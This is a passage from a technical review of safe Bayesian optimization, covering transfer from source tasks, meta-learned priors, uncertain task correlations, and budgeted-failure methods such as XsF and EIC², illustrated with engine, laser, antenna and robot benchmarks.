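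The source data must also lie close to the inputs being certified. With the Matérn-5/2 kernel and ρ = 0.99, a single source measurement one length scale from x has a correlation of only 0.52 with the target value at x. The measured value would have to be about 3.3 to certify x. Several source measurements around x work much better, because the model can interpolate between them. Transfer does not help in the second region if the source data do not cover it. It also does not help if the source has a similar safe region in a different part of the input space, because these kernels only link inputs that are close together.

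### Two kernels for related tasks

Li and colleagues use two kernels to describe how the tasks are related.

The *hierarchical kernel* treats the target as the source plus a correction:

q(x) = q_s(x) + residual(x)

The source function q_s and the residual have independent Gaussian process priors with kernels κ_s and κ_r. The covariance is therefore κ_s(x, x′) + κ_r(x, x′) between two target values and κ_s(x, x′) between any other pair. If the residual has a small variance, the tasks are nearly identical.

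The *linear model of coregionalization*, which originated in geostatistics, is more flexible. It builds both tasks from shared hidden patterns, each with its own kernel κ_l and its own weight in each task. With two patterns, the covariance between task i at x and task j at x′ is

Σ over l = 1, 2 of (a_li a_lj + b_ij) κ_l(x, x′)

Here a_li is the weight of pattern l in task i. The term b_ij is zero when the tasks differ and adds task-specific variance when they are the same. The weights can have opposite signs in the two tasks, so this model allows negative correlations, which the hierarchical kernel does not. If all the weights are zero for one task, the model treats the tasks as unrelated.

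#### Crossing the gap in the feedback loop

In the feedback loop, the target safety function is q(k) = k² − 1 and the safe seed is the gain 2. Suppose an engineer has a simulator of an earlier version of the loop and accurately knows its safety function, q_s(k) = k² − 1.2, for gains from −3 to 3. She uses the hierarchical kernel and gives the residual a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and a short length scale.

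Far from the target data, the lower bound on the safety value is q_s(k) − 2 × 0.5. At the gain −2 it is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, so the learner can certify −2 immediately. On that side of the gap, it certifies every gain from −3 to about −1.48, where q_s falls to 1. It does not certify the gains in the middle of the gap, because the simulator predicts they are unsafe. The first test near −1.48 shows a residual of about 0.2, and the learner then extends the certified set towards −1 in the usual way.

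The source acts like the informative prior mean discussed earlier, and the residual variance determines how much weight the learner gives it. Target tests near 2 improve the estimate of the residual only within a few length scales of 2. At −2, the learner still relies on the simulator and on the assumption that the residual is typically no larger there than elsewhere.

### The algorithm and its computing cost

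The method keeps the same exploration loop but replaces the single-task model with the joint one. In each round, the learner tests the certified input with the highest total entropy for the output of interest and the safety functions. The source dataset stays fixed.

Fitting the joint model takes a lot of computation. To invert Ω, a computer normally finds its *Cholesky factor*, a triangular matrix that gives Ω when multiplied by its own transpose. The number of operations grows as (M + N)³, and the computer has to repeat the factorization many times while fitting the kernel parameters after each new test.

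Li and colleagues reduce this cost by fitting the source part of the kernel once, to the source data alone, and then keeping it fixed. The factorization takes two steps:

1. Before exploration starts, the computer finds the Cholesky factor L_s of the source block K_ss + v_s I and stores it.
2. During exploration, it computes C = L_s⁻¹ K_st and then the Cholesky factor of the smaller matrix K_tt + vI − CᵀC.

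The blocks L_s, Cᵀ and the second factor together form the full Cholesky factor of Ω. The result is exact for a fixed source kernel. The repeated work now grows with M²N + MN² + N³. With 500 source measurements, this sum is about 1/6 of (M + N)³ for 120 target measurements and about 1/27 for 20.

Precomputation saves time only if the learner can estimate the source parameters without target data. The hierarchical kernel allows this because κ_s describes the source completely. In the coregionalization model, the learner cannot tell from source data alone which patterns the target shares, and Li and colleagues found that two-stage training could become unstable. They therefore use precomputation with the hierarchical kernel as their main method, and run the full joint fit with both kernels for comparison.

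### Benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested the method for active learning on six benchmarks, each with one safety variable.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Source measurements | Target seed | New target tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP1D | 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| GP2D | 2 | 250 | 20 | 100 |
| Branin | 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hartmann3 | 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| PEngine | 2 | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| GEngine | 13 | 500 | 20 | 200 |

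GP1D and GP2D use random functions drawn from a joint Gaussian process. Branin and Hartmann3 are standard test functions whose source versions use slightly different constants. The last two benchmarks use engine measurements. All learners used √β = 2 and required the noisy safety measurement, not just the underlying value, to satisfy the constraint.

#### How many safe regions each method entered

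To count regions, the researchers divided the input space into a fine grid and joined neighbouring safe cells. In two dimensions, neighbours had to share a side, so two cells that touched only at a corner could belong to different regions. They counted a region as entered if the learner made at least one test there. The table gives the average number of regions entered by the end of the run.

| Method | GP1D | GP2D | Branin |
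|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical kernel with precomputation | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Hierarchical kernel, full joint fit | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Coregionalization model, full joint fit | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Meta-learned prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Single-task learner | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

On Branin, every transfer run entered both safe regions, while the single-task learner never left the first. On GP1D, the main transfer method was less consistent. It entered an average of 1.79 safe regions, so it stayed in one region in at least 21% of runs, even though every target function had at least two. On GP2D, it entered an average of 2.77, but Li and colleagues do not give the average number available, so this could be most of them or only a few.

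The learner with a meta-learned prior (explained in the next section) rarely crossed a gap. Li and colleagues suggest that one source task may be too few, because meta-learning normally compares several tasks to find what they have in common.

#### Why the single-task learner sometimes crossed

The single-task learner averaged 1.29 regions on GP2D, so it left its first region in at most 29% of runs. It could have done so in at least two ways.

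Some gaps may have been so narrow that a learner could cross them without an unsafe test, by certifying inputs a short distance ahead of its data. In two dimensions, two regions can be far apart in most places but nearly touch in one. A gap can also be as thin as a single grid cell, because the counting rule treats cells that meet only at a corner as disconnected.

In other runs, the learner may have crossed by mistake. About 4.2% of its tests on GP2D were unsafe, compared with 0.5% on GP1D and none on Branin, where it never reached a second region. The published averages do not show how often each kind of crossing happened. Both kinds are consistent with the Gaussian process theorem.

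#### Safe tests and training times

The next table compares the precomputed hierarchical method with the single-task learner. The times are for fitting the models once at the end of a run.

| Benchmark | Safe tests, transfer | Safe tests, single-task | Fitting time, transfer | Fitting time, single-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP1D | 98.6% | 99.5% | 8.9 s | 6.9 s |
| GP2D | 97.4% | 95.8% | 10.7 s | 8.0 s |
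| Branin | 99.9% | 100% | 3.8 s | 4.7 s |
| Hartmann3 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 3.7 s | 4.1 s |
| PEngine | 100% | 100% | 9.6 s | 4.7 s |
| GEngine | 93.6% | 95.4% | 18.5 s | 10.5 s |

With √β = 2, at most about 2.3% of tests should be unsafe on average if the model is correct. Both methods exceeded this level on GP2D, Hartmann3 and GEngine, so their models were too confident there. On GEngine, about 13 of the transfer method's 200 tests were unsafe, compared with about 9 for the single-task learner. These failures did no harm because every benchmark used computed functions or recorded data, but 13 violations of a temperature limit might be unacceptable on a real engine.

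Transfer did not make exploration consistently more or less safe than single-task learning. The meta-learned prior did worse, with 84.0% of tests safe on Hartmann3 and 76.5% on GEngine.

The precomputation mattered most for the larger datasets. On PEngine, the full joint fit took 125 seconds with the hierarchical kernel and 616 seconds with the coregionalization model. On GEngine, it took 503 and 4,358 seconds. The slower methods did not give clearly better results. On GEngine, the coregionalization model wrongly certified many inputs as safe until its second refit, after 100 tests. Li and colleagues suspect that this model, which has more parameters, was overfitting.

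### What the engine data show

PEngine contains measurements from one engine prototype under two sets of conditions, one for the source task and one for the target. The learner had to model the engine's roughness while keeping its normalized temperature at or below 1. About 53% of the input space was safe. The transfer methods needed fewer tests to build an accurate model and cover the safe area, but the single-task learner also covered it by the end of the run. The same happened on Hartmann3. Li and colleagues infer that neither problem had clearly separated safe regions, so transfer only made learning faster.

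PEngine also favours the transfer methods because its tasks follow a joint model of the same general type as the learner's. The raw measurements did not keep two of the four engine settings constant, so the researchers fitted a joint Gaussian process to both datasets and used its predictions as the test system. The random functions in GP1D and GP2D also came from a coregionalization model with the Matérn-5/2 kernel. These tests show that the method works when its assumptions are roughly correct, but not how often real systems satisfy them.

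GEngine is a harder test because its source and target data come from two different engines. The learner had to model hydrocarbon emissions while keeping the normalized temperature between −1.5 and 0.5. Including past values of the engine settings raised the number of inputs to 13. Both hierarchical methods modelled the emissions about as well as the single-task learner and covered the safe area with far fewer target tests.

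The researchers could not count safe regions on GEngine because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs and noisy measurements make the boundaries uncertain. The direct evidence that transfer can cross gaps therefore comes only from synthetic functions with one or two inputs. The engine results show that data from a related engine can speed up safe exploration, which is useful even when there is no gap.

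### How the researchers chose the cases

For GP1D, GP2D and Branin, Li and colleagues generated pairs of tasks and kept only those that met three conditions:

- The target had at least two separate safe regions.
- Each of these regions contained inputs that were also safe in the source.
- In at least two of the regions, the inputs that were safe in both tasks made up more than 5% of the whole input space.

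The target seed in GP1D and GP2D came from the largest region that was safe in both tasks.

These conditions suit a test of whether a learner can use a good source to cross a gap, but they exclude cases where the source is misleading or uninformative beyond the gap. GP1D and GP2D use task weights drawn at random from a range symmetric around zero, so before selection a source was as likely to be negatively correlated with its target as positively correlated. Requiring large shared safe areas favours the positive cases. An engineer with an old prototype cannot apply this filter, because checking the overlap would require knowing where the new system is safe.

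In a further study on Branin, Li and colleagues used several source tasks and no longer required them to share the separate safe regions. Each source provided 20 or 30 measurements. Three sources gave much better results than one, but adding a fourth helped less than adding ten measurements to each source.

In a separate study with one source, more source measurements improved the model and enlarged the correctly certified area, but the improvement levelled off at about 100 measurements. The correlation example suggests that once the source data determine the source function well, the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the tasks, which only target tests can reduce.

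### When the assumed correlation is wrong

The 97.7% confidence behind each certificate in Li and colleagues' transfer method holds only if the joint model is correct. They do not prove that the method is safe when the assumed relationship between the tasks is wrong.

A fairly small error in the correlation can greatly increase the risk. In the example with one source measurement, a learner that assumes ρ = 0.9 calculates a 97.7% probability that a distant input is safe when the source value is 0.97, and certifies it. If the true correlation is 0.8, the probability is 90%, so a failure is more than four times as likely as calculated. The probability falls to 71% if the true correlation is 0.5, and to 50% if the tasks are unrelated.

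The learner normally estimates the correlation between tasks from the data, which is difficult with a small seed. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in optimization without safety constraints. In one experiment, the target and each source task had eight measurements apiece, and the true correlation was 0.80. When the source and target measurements were at different inputs, the average estimate was only 0.11 on one test function and 0.15 on another. In 70% of the runs on each function, at least one estimated correlation had the wrong sign.

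An estimate that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, because an estimate near 1 makes the learner treat the source as a copy of the target, while an estimate near zero only stops it from using the source. On the second function, the estimates reached 1 or −1 in 60% of the runs.

Hvarfner and colleagues recommend measuring the target at some of the source inputs. When all eight target measurements were at source inputs, the average estimates rose to 0.62 and 0.49, and the share of runs with the wrong sign fell to 10% and 30%. They also recommend ruling out negative correlations, which the hierarchical kernel already does.

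The benchmarks of Li and colleagues had far more source data, but this does not solve the problem, because the smaller dataset limits how precisely the learner can estimate the correlation. Hvarfner and colleagues give a lower bound on the standard error for N inputs measured in both tasks:

(1 − ρ²) / √(N(1 + ρ²))

With ρ = 0.8 and N = 10, the bound is about 0.09, almost as large as the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 in the example above. The bound treats the ten pairs as independent, but seed inputs that lie close together have similar values and so provide less information. If the ten pairs provide only as much information as two independent pairs, the bound rises to about 0.2.

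#### Agreement in one region may not carry over

Even a perfect estimate from the first region might not apply beyond the gap. Both kernels assume that the tasks are related in the same way throughout the input space. Suppose the new version of the feedback loop has an amplifier that behaves normally at positive gains but fails at negative ones, so that q(−2) is −1. The simulator predicts 2.8, so the residual at −2 is −3.8, or 7.6 times its assumed standard deviation. The model gives a residual that large almost no probability. Every test near the seed agrees with the simulator, so the learner certifies −2 and tests an unsafe gain.

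The rival-function argument applies here too. A target that matches the source in the first region but is unsafe everywhere else produces the same data there as a target that matches the source everywhere. Source data cannot rule out this rival, since they come from a different system. The joint model only makes it improbable, by assuming that the difference between the tasks is small and similar on both sides of the gap.

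When the tasks are unrelated, Li and colleagues say the learner may perform like a single-task learner if the joint kernel can reduce to a single-task kernel, as the coregionalization model can. Otherwise, the learner may model the target poorly. Both outcomes concern performance, and the first also requires enough target data to show that the tasks are unrelated.

The hierarchical kernel cannot ignore the source, even when it is unrelated to the target. Suppose the source and target are independent and each has variance 1. Their difference has variance 2, so even a learner that estimates this variance correctly will certify a distant input when the source value there is at least 2.83. The probability of such a value is only about 0.2%, but an input certified this way has only a 50% chance of being safe. The model treats the residual as independent of the source, but here a high source value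 makes a large negative residual likely.

A learner can account for some of this uncertainty by considering a range of possible correlations between the tasks instead of a single estimate. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023) derive confidence bounds this way in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, but the bounds require a correct prior over those correlations.

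## Meta-learned priors and uncertain task similarity

The joint model certifies inputs across a gap by assuming that the source and target differ in a particular way. An engineer with data from many earlier tasks can instead estimate how much such tasks usually differ. *Meta-learning* does this by fitting a prior to the earlier tasks and using it for the next one. The old measurements affect the new model only through its prior mean and kernel, whereas a joint model includes each measurement individually.

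### Fitting a prior to earlier tasks

Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, developed a version for safe exploration called SaMBO. Its prior is a Gaussian process whose mean and kernel come from small neural networks. One network gives the mean at each input. The other, Φ, turns each input into a list of features, and the kernel is

κ(x, x′) = s·exp(−|Φ(x) − Φ(x′)|² / 2l)

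where s and l are also learned. The correlation between two inputs therefore depends on how similar their features are, not directly on the distance between them.

Suppose there are n earlier tasks and task i has M_i measurements. Training adjusts the networks to minimize the average over tasks of

−(1/M_i)·log p(data from task i) + λ_i·KL(learned prior, plain prior)

with λ_i = 1/√n + 1/(nM_i)

The first term is small when the learned prior gives the task's data a high probability. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned prior is from a plain Gaussian process with zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel. Each training step evaluates the divergence at 20 inputs, 10 from the earlier data and 10 drawn at random from the whole domain. Where the earlier tasks have no data, only this second term constrains the prior directly, and it pulls the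 mean towards zero and the uncertainty towards that of the plain Gaussian process. The technique, called F-PACOH, comes from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, which aimed to keep uncertainty high in regions with too little training data.

### Checking the confidence on old data

If the plain prior is overconfident, the learned prior probably will be too. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore choose the plain prior's variance and length scale by testing them on the earlier tasks. For each task and every possible t, they fit the model to the first t measurements and predict the rest. They check the predictions at 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%. At the 90% level, for example, at least 90% of the remaining measurements must lie inside the predicted intervals.

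For the safety function, the method accepts only settings that pass at every level, on every task and for every t. It then picks the one with the smallest average standard deviation, because narrower intervals let the learner certify more inputs. The search needs only about 20 trial settings, because a larger variance or a shorter length scale almost always makes the model more cautious, so one failed setting also rules out all less cautious ones.

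This check covers only inputs where the earlier tasks have data. In the experiments, all of this data came from SafeOpt runs with cautious settings and contained only safe measurements. If the earlier runs never crossed a gap, a model can pass every check without predicting anything on the far side.

### Results on a positioning system

Rothfuss and colleagues tested SaMBO on a simulated linear axis from a machine that positions semiconductor wafers for inspection. The learner tuned three controller gains to reduce the position error while keeping vibrations within a safety limit. The tasks differed in the size of the step the axis had to make, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. The training data came from 20 earlier tasks with 400 measurements each.

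They combined the learned prior with SafeOpt and with GoOSE, a related algorithm that expands the certified set only towards inputs that look promising. On at least four new tasks, with five runs per task, both combinations found good gains in fewer tests than the same algorithms with a plain prior. No run violated the constraint. The plain versions also used the calibrated length scale and variance, so the speed-up came from what the networks had learned beyond those two hyperparameters.

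The comparison excludes the 8,000 earlier measurements, far more than the 200 tests in a new run. The method makes sense when those data already exist, for example because a manufacturer has tuned many similar machines.

On a synthetic benchmark, Rothfuss and colleagues varied the amount of training data. A prior learned from only 10 earlier tasks brought GoOSE much closer to the optimum after 100 tests than the plain prior did. Doubling the number of tasks helped much more than doubling the number of measurements per task.

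None of these experiments tests whether the prior can help a learner cross a gap. The researchers added a quadratic term to the synthetic benchmark's safety function to connect most of the safe regions. They also acknowledge that SaMBO may be unsafe when there is too little earlier data or the new task differs systematically from the old ones.

### Why the prior usually speeds expansion without crossing a gap

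Suppose first that the learner takes only a length scale from the earlier tasks. With a squared-exponential kernel, a prior variance of 1, a safety threshold of 0 and √β = 2, a noise-free measurement of 1 lets the learner certify inputs up to 0.47 length scales away as safe. If the earlier tasks justify a length scale of 1 instead of a cautious 0.5, that distance grows from 0.24 to 0.47 units, and the learner covers its region in about half as many steps. With either length scale, the distance still shrinks to zero at the edge of the gap.

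A learned mean can do more, because it does not fade with distance from the new task's data. Suppose earlier versions of the feedback loop had safety functions k² − c, where c averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the earlier data cover all gains from −3 to 3, and we ignore the pull towards the plain prior, the learned prior at −2 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The lower bound is 2.6, so the learner can certify −2 as safe before its first test.

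If every earlier run started at a gain of 2 and used SafeOpt, those runs contain no data from negative gains. Training then pulls the prior at a gain of −2 towards a mean of 0. With a standard deviation of 1, the lower bound there is −2, so the learner cannot certify the second region. A prior can help the learner cross a gap only if someone has already collected data beyond it, for instance with a second safe seed or in a simulator.

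The learned kernel could also connect the two regions if the network learned to compare squared gains, as the symmetric kernel described earlier does. It could learn this symmetry only from data on both sides of the gap.

#### The benchmarks with one source task

In Li and colleagues' transfer benchmarks, the source tasks had safe inputs in the second regions, so a lack of relevant data probably does not explain why exploration with the meta-learned prior rarely crossed a gap.

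The training formula supports their suggestion that one source task was too few. The weight λ on the plain prior is 0.22 with 20 tasks of 400 measurements each, but 1.01 with one task of 100 measurements, as in two of the three benchmarks with separate regions. For a single input with all variances fixed at 1, the mean that minimizes the formula is the source value divided by 1 + λ, which is 82% of the source value for λ = 0.22 but only 50% for λ = 1.01. The full method compares 20 inputs at a time and can also change the variance, so it will shrink the mean by a different amount.

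A single function also cannot show how much functions vary between tasks. A prior fitted to it may treat the source's shape as typical of every task, which makes the learner overconfident, or as one random draw among many, which keeps the learner near its seed. Li and colleagues fixed the learned parameters before exploration began, so the learner could not correct them with target data, whereas the joint models kept updating their estimate of how the tasks differed.

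### Confidence bounds for an uncertain correlation

When only one or two source tasks are available, the engineer can keep the joint model and allow for error in the correlation between tasks. Lübsen and colleagues multiply an ordinary kernel by a fixed correlation for each pair of tasks. They place a prior over the matrix of these correlations instead of starting with a single estimate.

After each test, the learner updates this distribution by sampling plausible matrices. It then finds a set of matrices containing most of the probability, say 95%, and picks a reference matrix A for its predictions. For any other matrix B, the largest eigenvalue of A⁻¹B limits how much larger the predicted variance could be under B than under A. If γ² is the largest such value in the set, multiplying the standard deviation under A by γ covers every matrix in the set.

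The predicted mean also depends on the correlation, so the theorem adds a second term. With v for the noise variance and |z| for the length of the vector of all measurements from all tasks, the bound is

|q(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (γ√β + 2η|z|/√v)·σ(x)

Here √β is large enough for every matrix in the set, and η, which is at least 1, is a second factor that compares the matrices in the opposite direction. The bound holds for all inputs and tasks at once. If the set contains 95% of the probability and the original bounds hold with probability 95%, the new bound holds with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

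The guarantee depends on the prior over correlations and the rest of the kernel being right. It also assumes each correlation is the same throughout the input space. In the earlier example of an amplifier that fails only at negative gains, the data near the seed would favour a high correlation, and the learner could wrongly certify −2 as safe.

#### What caution costs in reach

The first term alone can make the learner much more conservative about distant inputs. The table adds one noise-free source measurement to the earlier example and uses the reference correlation that minimizes γ.

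| What the learner knows about the correlation | Smallest source value that certifies the target | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.9 | 0.97 | 17% |
| It is between 0.85 and 0.95 | 1.23 | 11% |
| It is between 0.5 and 0.95 | 3.01 | 0.1% |

Uncertainty about task similarity has little effect when the range of plausible values is narrow, but when the range is wide, the learner can hardly use the source data at all. To narrow the range, it needs target measurements at inputs where it also has source data, and it can collect these only in the region it has already entered.

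The second term is far more restrictive. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, μ(x) = aᵀz, for some list of weights a. The posterior variance includes the noise in this sum, so σ(x) is at least √v·|a|. It follows that

|μ(x)| ≤ |a|·|z| ≤ σ(x)·|z|/√v

The second term of the bound is at least twice the right-hand side, so it is at least twice as large as the predicted mean at every input. If the prior mean is zero and the threshold is zero or more, the lower bound is therefore always below the threshold. A learner that applied the full theorem could not certify any input as safe, even one it had already tested many times.

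Lübsen and colleagues left the second term out of their experiments to avoid overly conservative bounds, reasoning that only the main task had to be safe. Omitting it makes the method usable but gives up the theorem's guarantee. In the last row of the table, a source value of 3.01 is enough to certify the target. If the true correlation is 0.5, the target then has about a 4.1% chance of being unsafe, rather than the 2.3% intended with √β = 2.

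#### Tests on a laser system

The experiments simulated the laser synchronization system at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The learner tuned the controllers of a chain of lasers and could also try settings on two imperfect models of the chain, where unsafe settings do no harm. It ran 15 evaluations on these models for each test on the main system.

With two lasers, the learner found the optimum at every level of model error, but it needed more tests on the main system when the models were worse. With five lasers and model errors of up to 10%, it found better settings in fewer tests than a single-task safe optimizer and a line-search method. Sampling the correlations doubled the computing time per round compared with an ordinary joint model. The results do not show whether the system had separate safe regions or whether the learner entered more than one.

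### Pooling data from other antennas

A mobile network offers many related tasks because its antennas have similar settings to tune. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, from February 2026, describes CoSBO, an algorithm that borrows data from the most similar antenna. Because a new antenna has no data on the setting being tuned, CoSBO judges similarity on a different setting that all the antennas have already explored. For example, to tune a new antenna's tilt, it looks for the antenna whose performance varies most similarly with beam width. It then adds 10 of that antenna's tilt measurements to the new antenna's model and runs SafeOpt.

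In one illustrated run, the learner used data from other tasks to certify three separate regions at the start, then explored all three. Pooled data can therefore certify inputs far from the seed, but this run does not establish that the learner crossed an unsafe gap, because the inputs between the regions may be safe but not yet certified.

The main experiments did not address disconnected regions either. They covered 15 simulated networks with 10 starting points each and recorded the best performance found after each test. With well-matched antennas, CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven tests sooner than SafeOpt, which could save a week in a live network where each test takes a day. For beam width, the two methods' results largely overlapped. When the researchers chose the least similar antennas, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt.

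CoSBO does not widen its bounds to account for an uncertain correlation. It attaches the estimated correlation to each borrowed measurement as an extra input coordinate and gives the new antenna's own measurements the value 1. The kernel then treats borrowed data as less relevant the further their coordinate is from 1. The published settings list a single length scale of 1. If it also applies to this coordinate, the kernel still assigns a correlation of 0.70 between a borrowed measurement whose estimated correlation is 0.15 and the new antenna's value at the same setting. The learner could then certify a distant setting as safe using data from an antenna that behaves quite differently. The paper proposes a minimum correlation for borrowed data as a future safeguard.

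## Methods that allow a limited amount of failure

An experimenter who has neither source data from beyond the gap nor a backup controller that can act in time can still cross the gap by accepting that some tests will fail. The rival-function argument applies only to learners that guarantee safety. For other learners, the main concerns are how many failures a crossing requires and how severe they are.

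### What a blind search costs

Suppose a fraction v of the unexplored inputs is safe, and the learner guesses uniformly at random among them until it finds a safe input or has failed B times. All B guesses fail with probability (1 − v)^B, so the learner finds a safe input with probability 1 − (1 − v)^B.

| Share of unexplored inputs that is safe | Budget of 5 failures | Budget of 10 | Budget of 15 |
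|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

In the feedback loop, a learner that has explored the gains from 1 to 3 has yet to explore the range from −3 to 1, half of which is safe. With a budget of three failures, it has an 87.5% chance of finding the second region.

More parameters make the search much harder. If the second region covers 30% of the range of each parameter, it fills 9% of the space with two parameters but only 0.07% with six, so a blind search over six parameters would fail about 1,370 times on average before it succeeded. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (Ascia, Raponi and colleagues, 2025) warns that when the acceptable regions are small and irregular, even a model-based search may use much of its budget finding its first acceptable input.

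A model can improve on blind guessing by learning from failures. Suppose the unexplored area consists of ten equal cells and only one of them is safe. If the learner knows that all inputs in a cell are alike, it never tries the same cell twice. With a budget of five failures, its chance of success is 50%, compared with 41% for blind guessing, and with a budget of ten it is certain to succeed. If each cell is equally likely to be the safe one, no search rule can do better. To improve further, the learner needs evidence about where the safe inputs are, such as a trend in the safety values.

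If a Gaussian process has a length scale much shorter than the distance between guesses, one failure has almost no effect on its prediction for the next guess, so the search is again blind guessing. If the length scale is too long, the search can do worse than that. In the feedback loop, failures at gains of 0 and −0.8 could make the model predict that −1.2 is also unsafe, although it lies in the second safe region.

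### Small violations

If the safety function dips only slightly below the threshold in the gap, tolerating slight violations may be enough to cross it. Li and colleagues cite *Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* (Sergeyev, Candelieri and colleagues, 2019) as a method for such gaps. However, that paper allows no violations, and it states that "there is no way to go through unsafe zones" to a region without a seed.

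The δ in the title is a bound on the measurement noise, not a tolerated violation. If E is this bound, the algorithm certifies x from a measurement y at x′ when

y − 2E − L·|x − x′| ≥ T

Sergeyev and colleagues subtract E twice, rather than once as in the LoSBO rule described earlier, because they require the noisy reading at x, not just the true value, to clear the threshold. The segment proof applies here too, so their algorithm cannot cross any gap, however narrow.

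The method can get past a stretch where the function comes close to the threshold without crossing it. The certified steps become very short there, and an unlucky low reading can stop the expansion. The learner therefore repeats the measurement, up to 15 times in the experiments, and uses the highest reading, which gives the tightest bound on the true value. It stops repeating once the highest and lowest readings differ by almost 2E, because the highest must then be close to its maximum possible value.

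If L and E are correct, no test violates the threshold. The experiments used 18 functions of one variable, with noise of up to 10% of each function's range. Each run took 63 to about 1,400 measurements, which is a lot for a single parameter.

If small violations are tolerable, a simpler option is to lower the threshold from T to T − η and run an ordinary safe-exploration algorithm. With precise enough measurements, the learner can then cross any gap where q stays above T − η. On a line, this includes every gap narrower than 2η/L, because each point in such a gap is less than η/L from an edge, where q equals T. In the feedback loop, q falls to −1 at a gain of 0, so η would have to exceed 1. A learner using SafeOpt would then test unstable gains on its way across. Lowering the threshold limits the severity of each violation but not the number of violations.

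### A fixed number of failures

Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, limit the number of violations instead. The experimenter sets a total number of tests and a maximum number of failures. Their algorithm, XsF, does not need a safe seed. Once it has found a safe input, it chooses each test in one of two modes:

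- In cautious mode, it considers only inputs whose modelled probability of being safe is at least ρ, and tests the one with the highest score.
- In risky mode, it multiplies each input's score by its probability of being safe and tests the input with the highest product, wherever it is.

The risky mode can jump across a gap because it has no minimum probability of safety. The score reflects how likely the cost function f is to pass through a target level u near the input, where u is a guess at the lowest achievable cost. In one dimension it is

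score(x) = p(f(x) = u) · E[ |f′(x)| given f(x) = u ]

averaged over plausible values of u. Early in the search, u may lie far below the costs measured so far, which favours uncertain inputs. Later it moves close to the best measured cost, which favours inputs near the best ones.

#### How caution grows as the budget shrinks

XsF uses the risky mode when ρ is at most 0.5 and the cautious mode otherwise. After each test, it updates ρ through z = Φ⁻¹(ρ), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ρ:

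new z = z + (z_safe − z)·F/b + (z_risk − z)·b/(2r)

Here F is 1 if the test failed and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures still allowed, and r is the number of tests left. The targets z_safe and z_risk correspond to ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01. Each failure makes the learner more cautious, especially when few allowed failures remain. Between failures, ρ moves back towards 0.01.

Suppose the learner starts at ρ = 0.1 with 100 tests and 10 permitted failures. If its first four tests fail, ρ rises to 0.18, 0.28, 0.41 and then 0.55, and the learner switches to cautious mode. Once the learner has used all 10 permitted failures, ρ goes to 0.99 and stays there.

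This rule doesn't guarantee that the learner stays within its budget. At ρ = 0.99, a test may have a 1% chance of failing. Over 60 such tests, the chance of at least one further failure could reach 45%, even if the model is correct and the failures are independent.

#### Experiments with XsF

Marco and colleagues compared XsF to expected improvement with constraints, which failed 7 to 10 times per run on the Furuta pendulum, and to predictive entropy search, which picks the tests that reveal most about the optimum. They allowed each method up to 100 tests and 10 failures, and repeated each experiment 50 times. The table gives the average distance from the optimal value and the number of safe tests out of 100.

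| Method | Distance, 6 parameters | Safe tests | Distance, 10 parameters | Safe tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement with constraints | 0.33 | 68 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Predictive entropy search | 0.14 | 61 | 0.74 | 16 |
| XsF | 0.09 | 90 | 0.70 | 28 |

The other two methods stopped when they reached the limit of 10 failures, which partly explains why they had so few safe tests. With ten parameters, XsF averaged only 28 safe tests, so many of its runs must also have stopped early or exceeded that limit.

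These benchmarks do not test whether XsF can cross a gap, because their safe area is connected and a learner can go around the separate unsafe areas inside it. In two further experiments, XsF tuned the compression of a neural network, with 20 tests and 5 failures, and a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 100 tests and 15 failures. It found the best settings in both, but neither experiment shows whether the safe settings formed separate regions.

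### Failures that return no measurement

When a robot falls over, the test may return no useful safety value, only the fact that it fell. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) develops a Gaussian process model for this case. The model uses the measured safety value from each successful test, but only the fact that the value was below the threshold from each failed one. It also estimates the threshold, which must be no higher than the lowest safety value measured in a successful test. The paper's algorithm, EIC², applies expected improvement with constraints to this model and sets no limit on the number of failures.

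Unlike the XsF benchmarks, the synthetic problems used to compare SafeOpt and EIC² had separate safe regions. The constraint divided the space into equal boxes and made alternate boxes safe, like the squares of one colour on a chessboard. With two parameters, there were two safe squares, which met only where the constraint was exactly at its limit. All of SafeOpt's evaluations were safe, but it never left the square it started in. EIC² found better inputs, and 79% of its evaluations were safe.

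EIC² failed in about 21 of every 100 tests, more than crossing the gap required. A third of the area outside the first square was safe, so random sampling there would have failed only twice on average before finding the other safe square. EIC² is designed to find the best input, not to minimize failures.

The researchers also used EIC² to teach a real four-legged robot to jump. High jumps need a lot of current, but too much shuts down the motors and the robot crashes. The learner tuned four controller gains in 50 trials, at least 10 of which failed. Its best jump reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after manual tuning, a 34% greater rise from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres. The best gains were close to the region of failures, so a more cautious learner might have missed them. The experiment does not show that the search crossed a gap between safe regions.

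#### Later work on crashes

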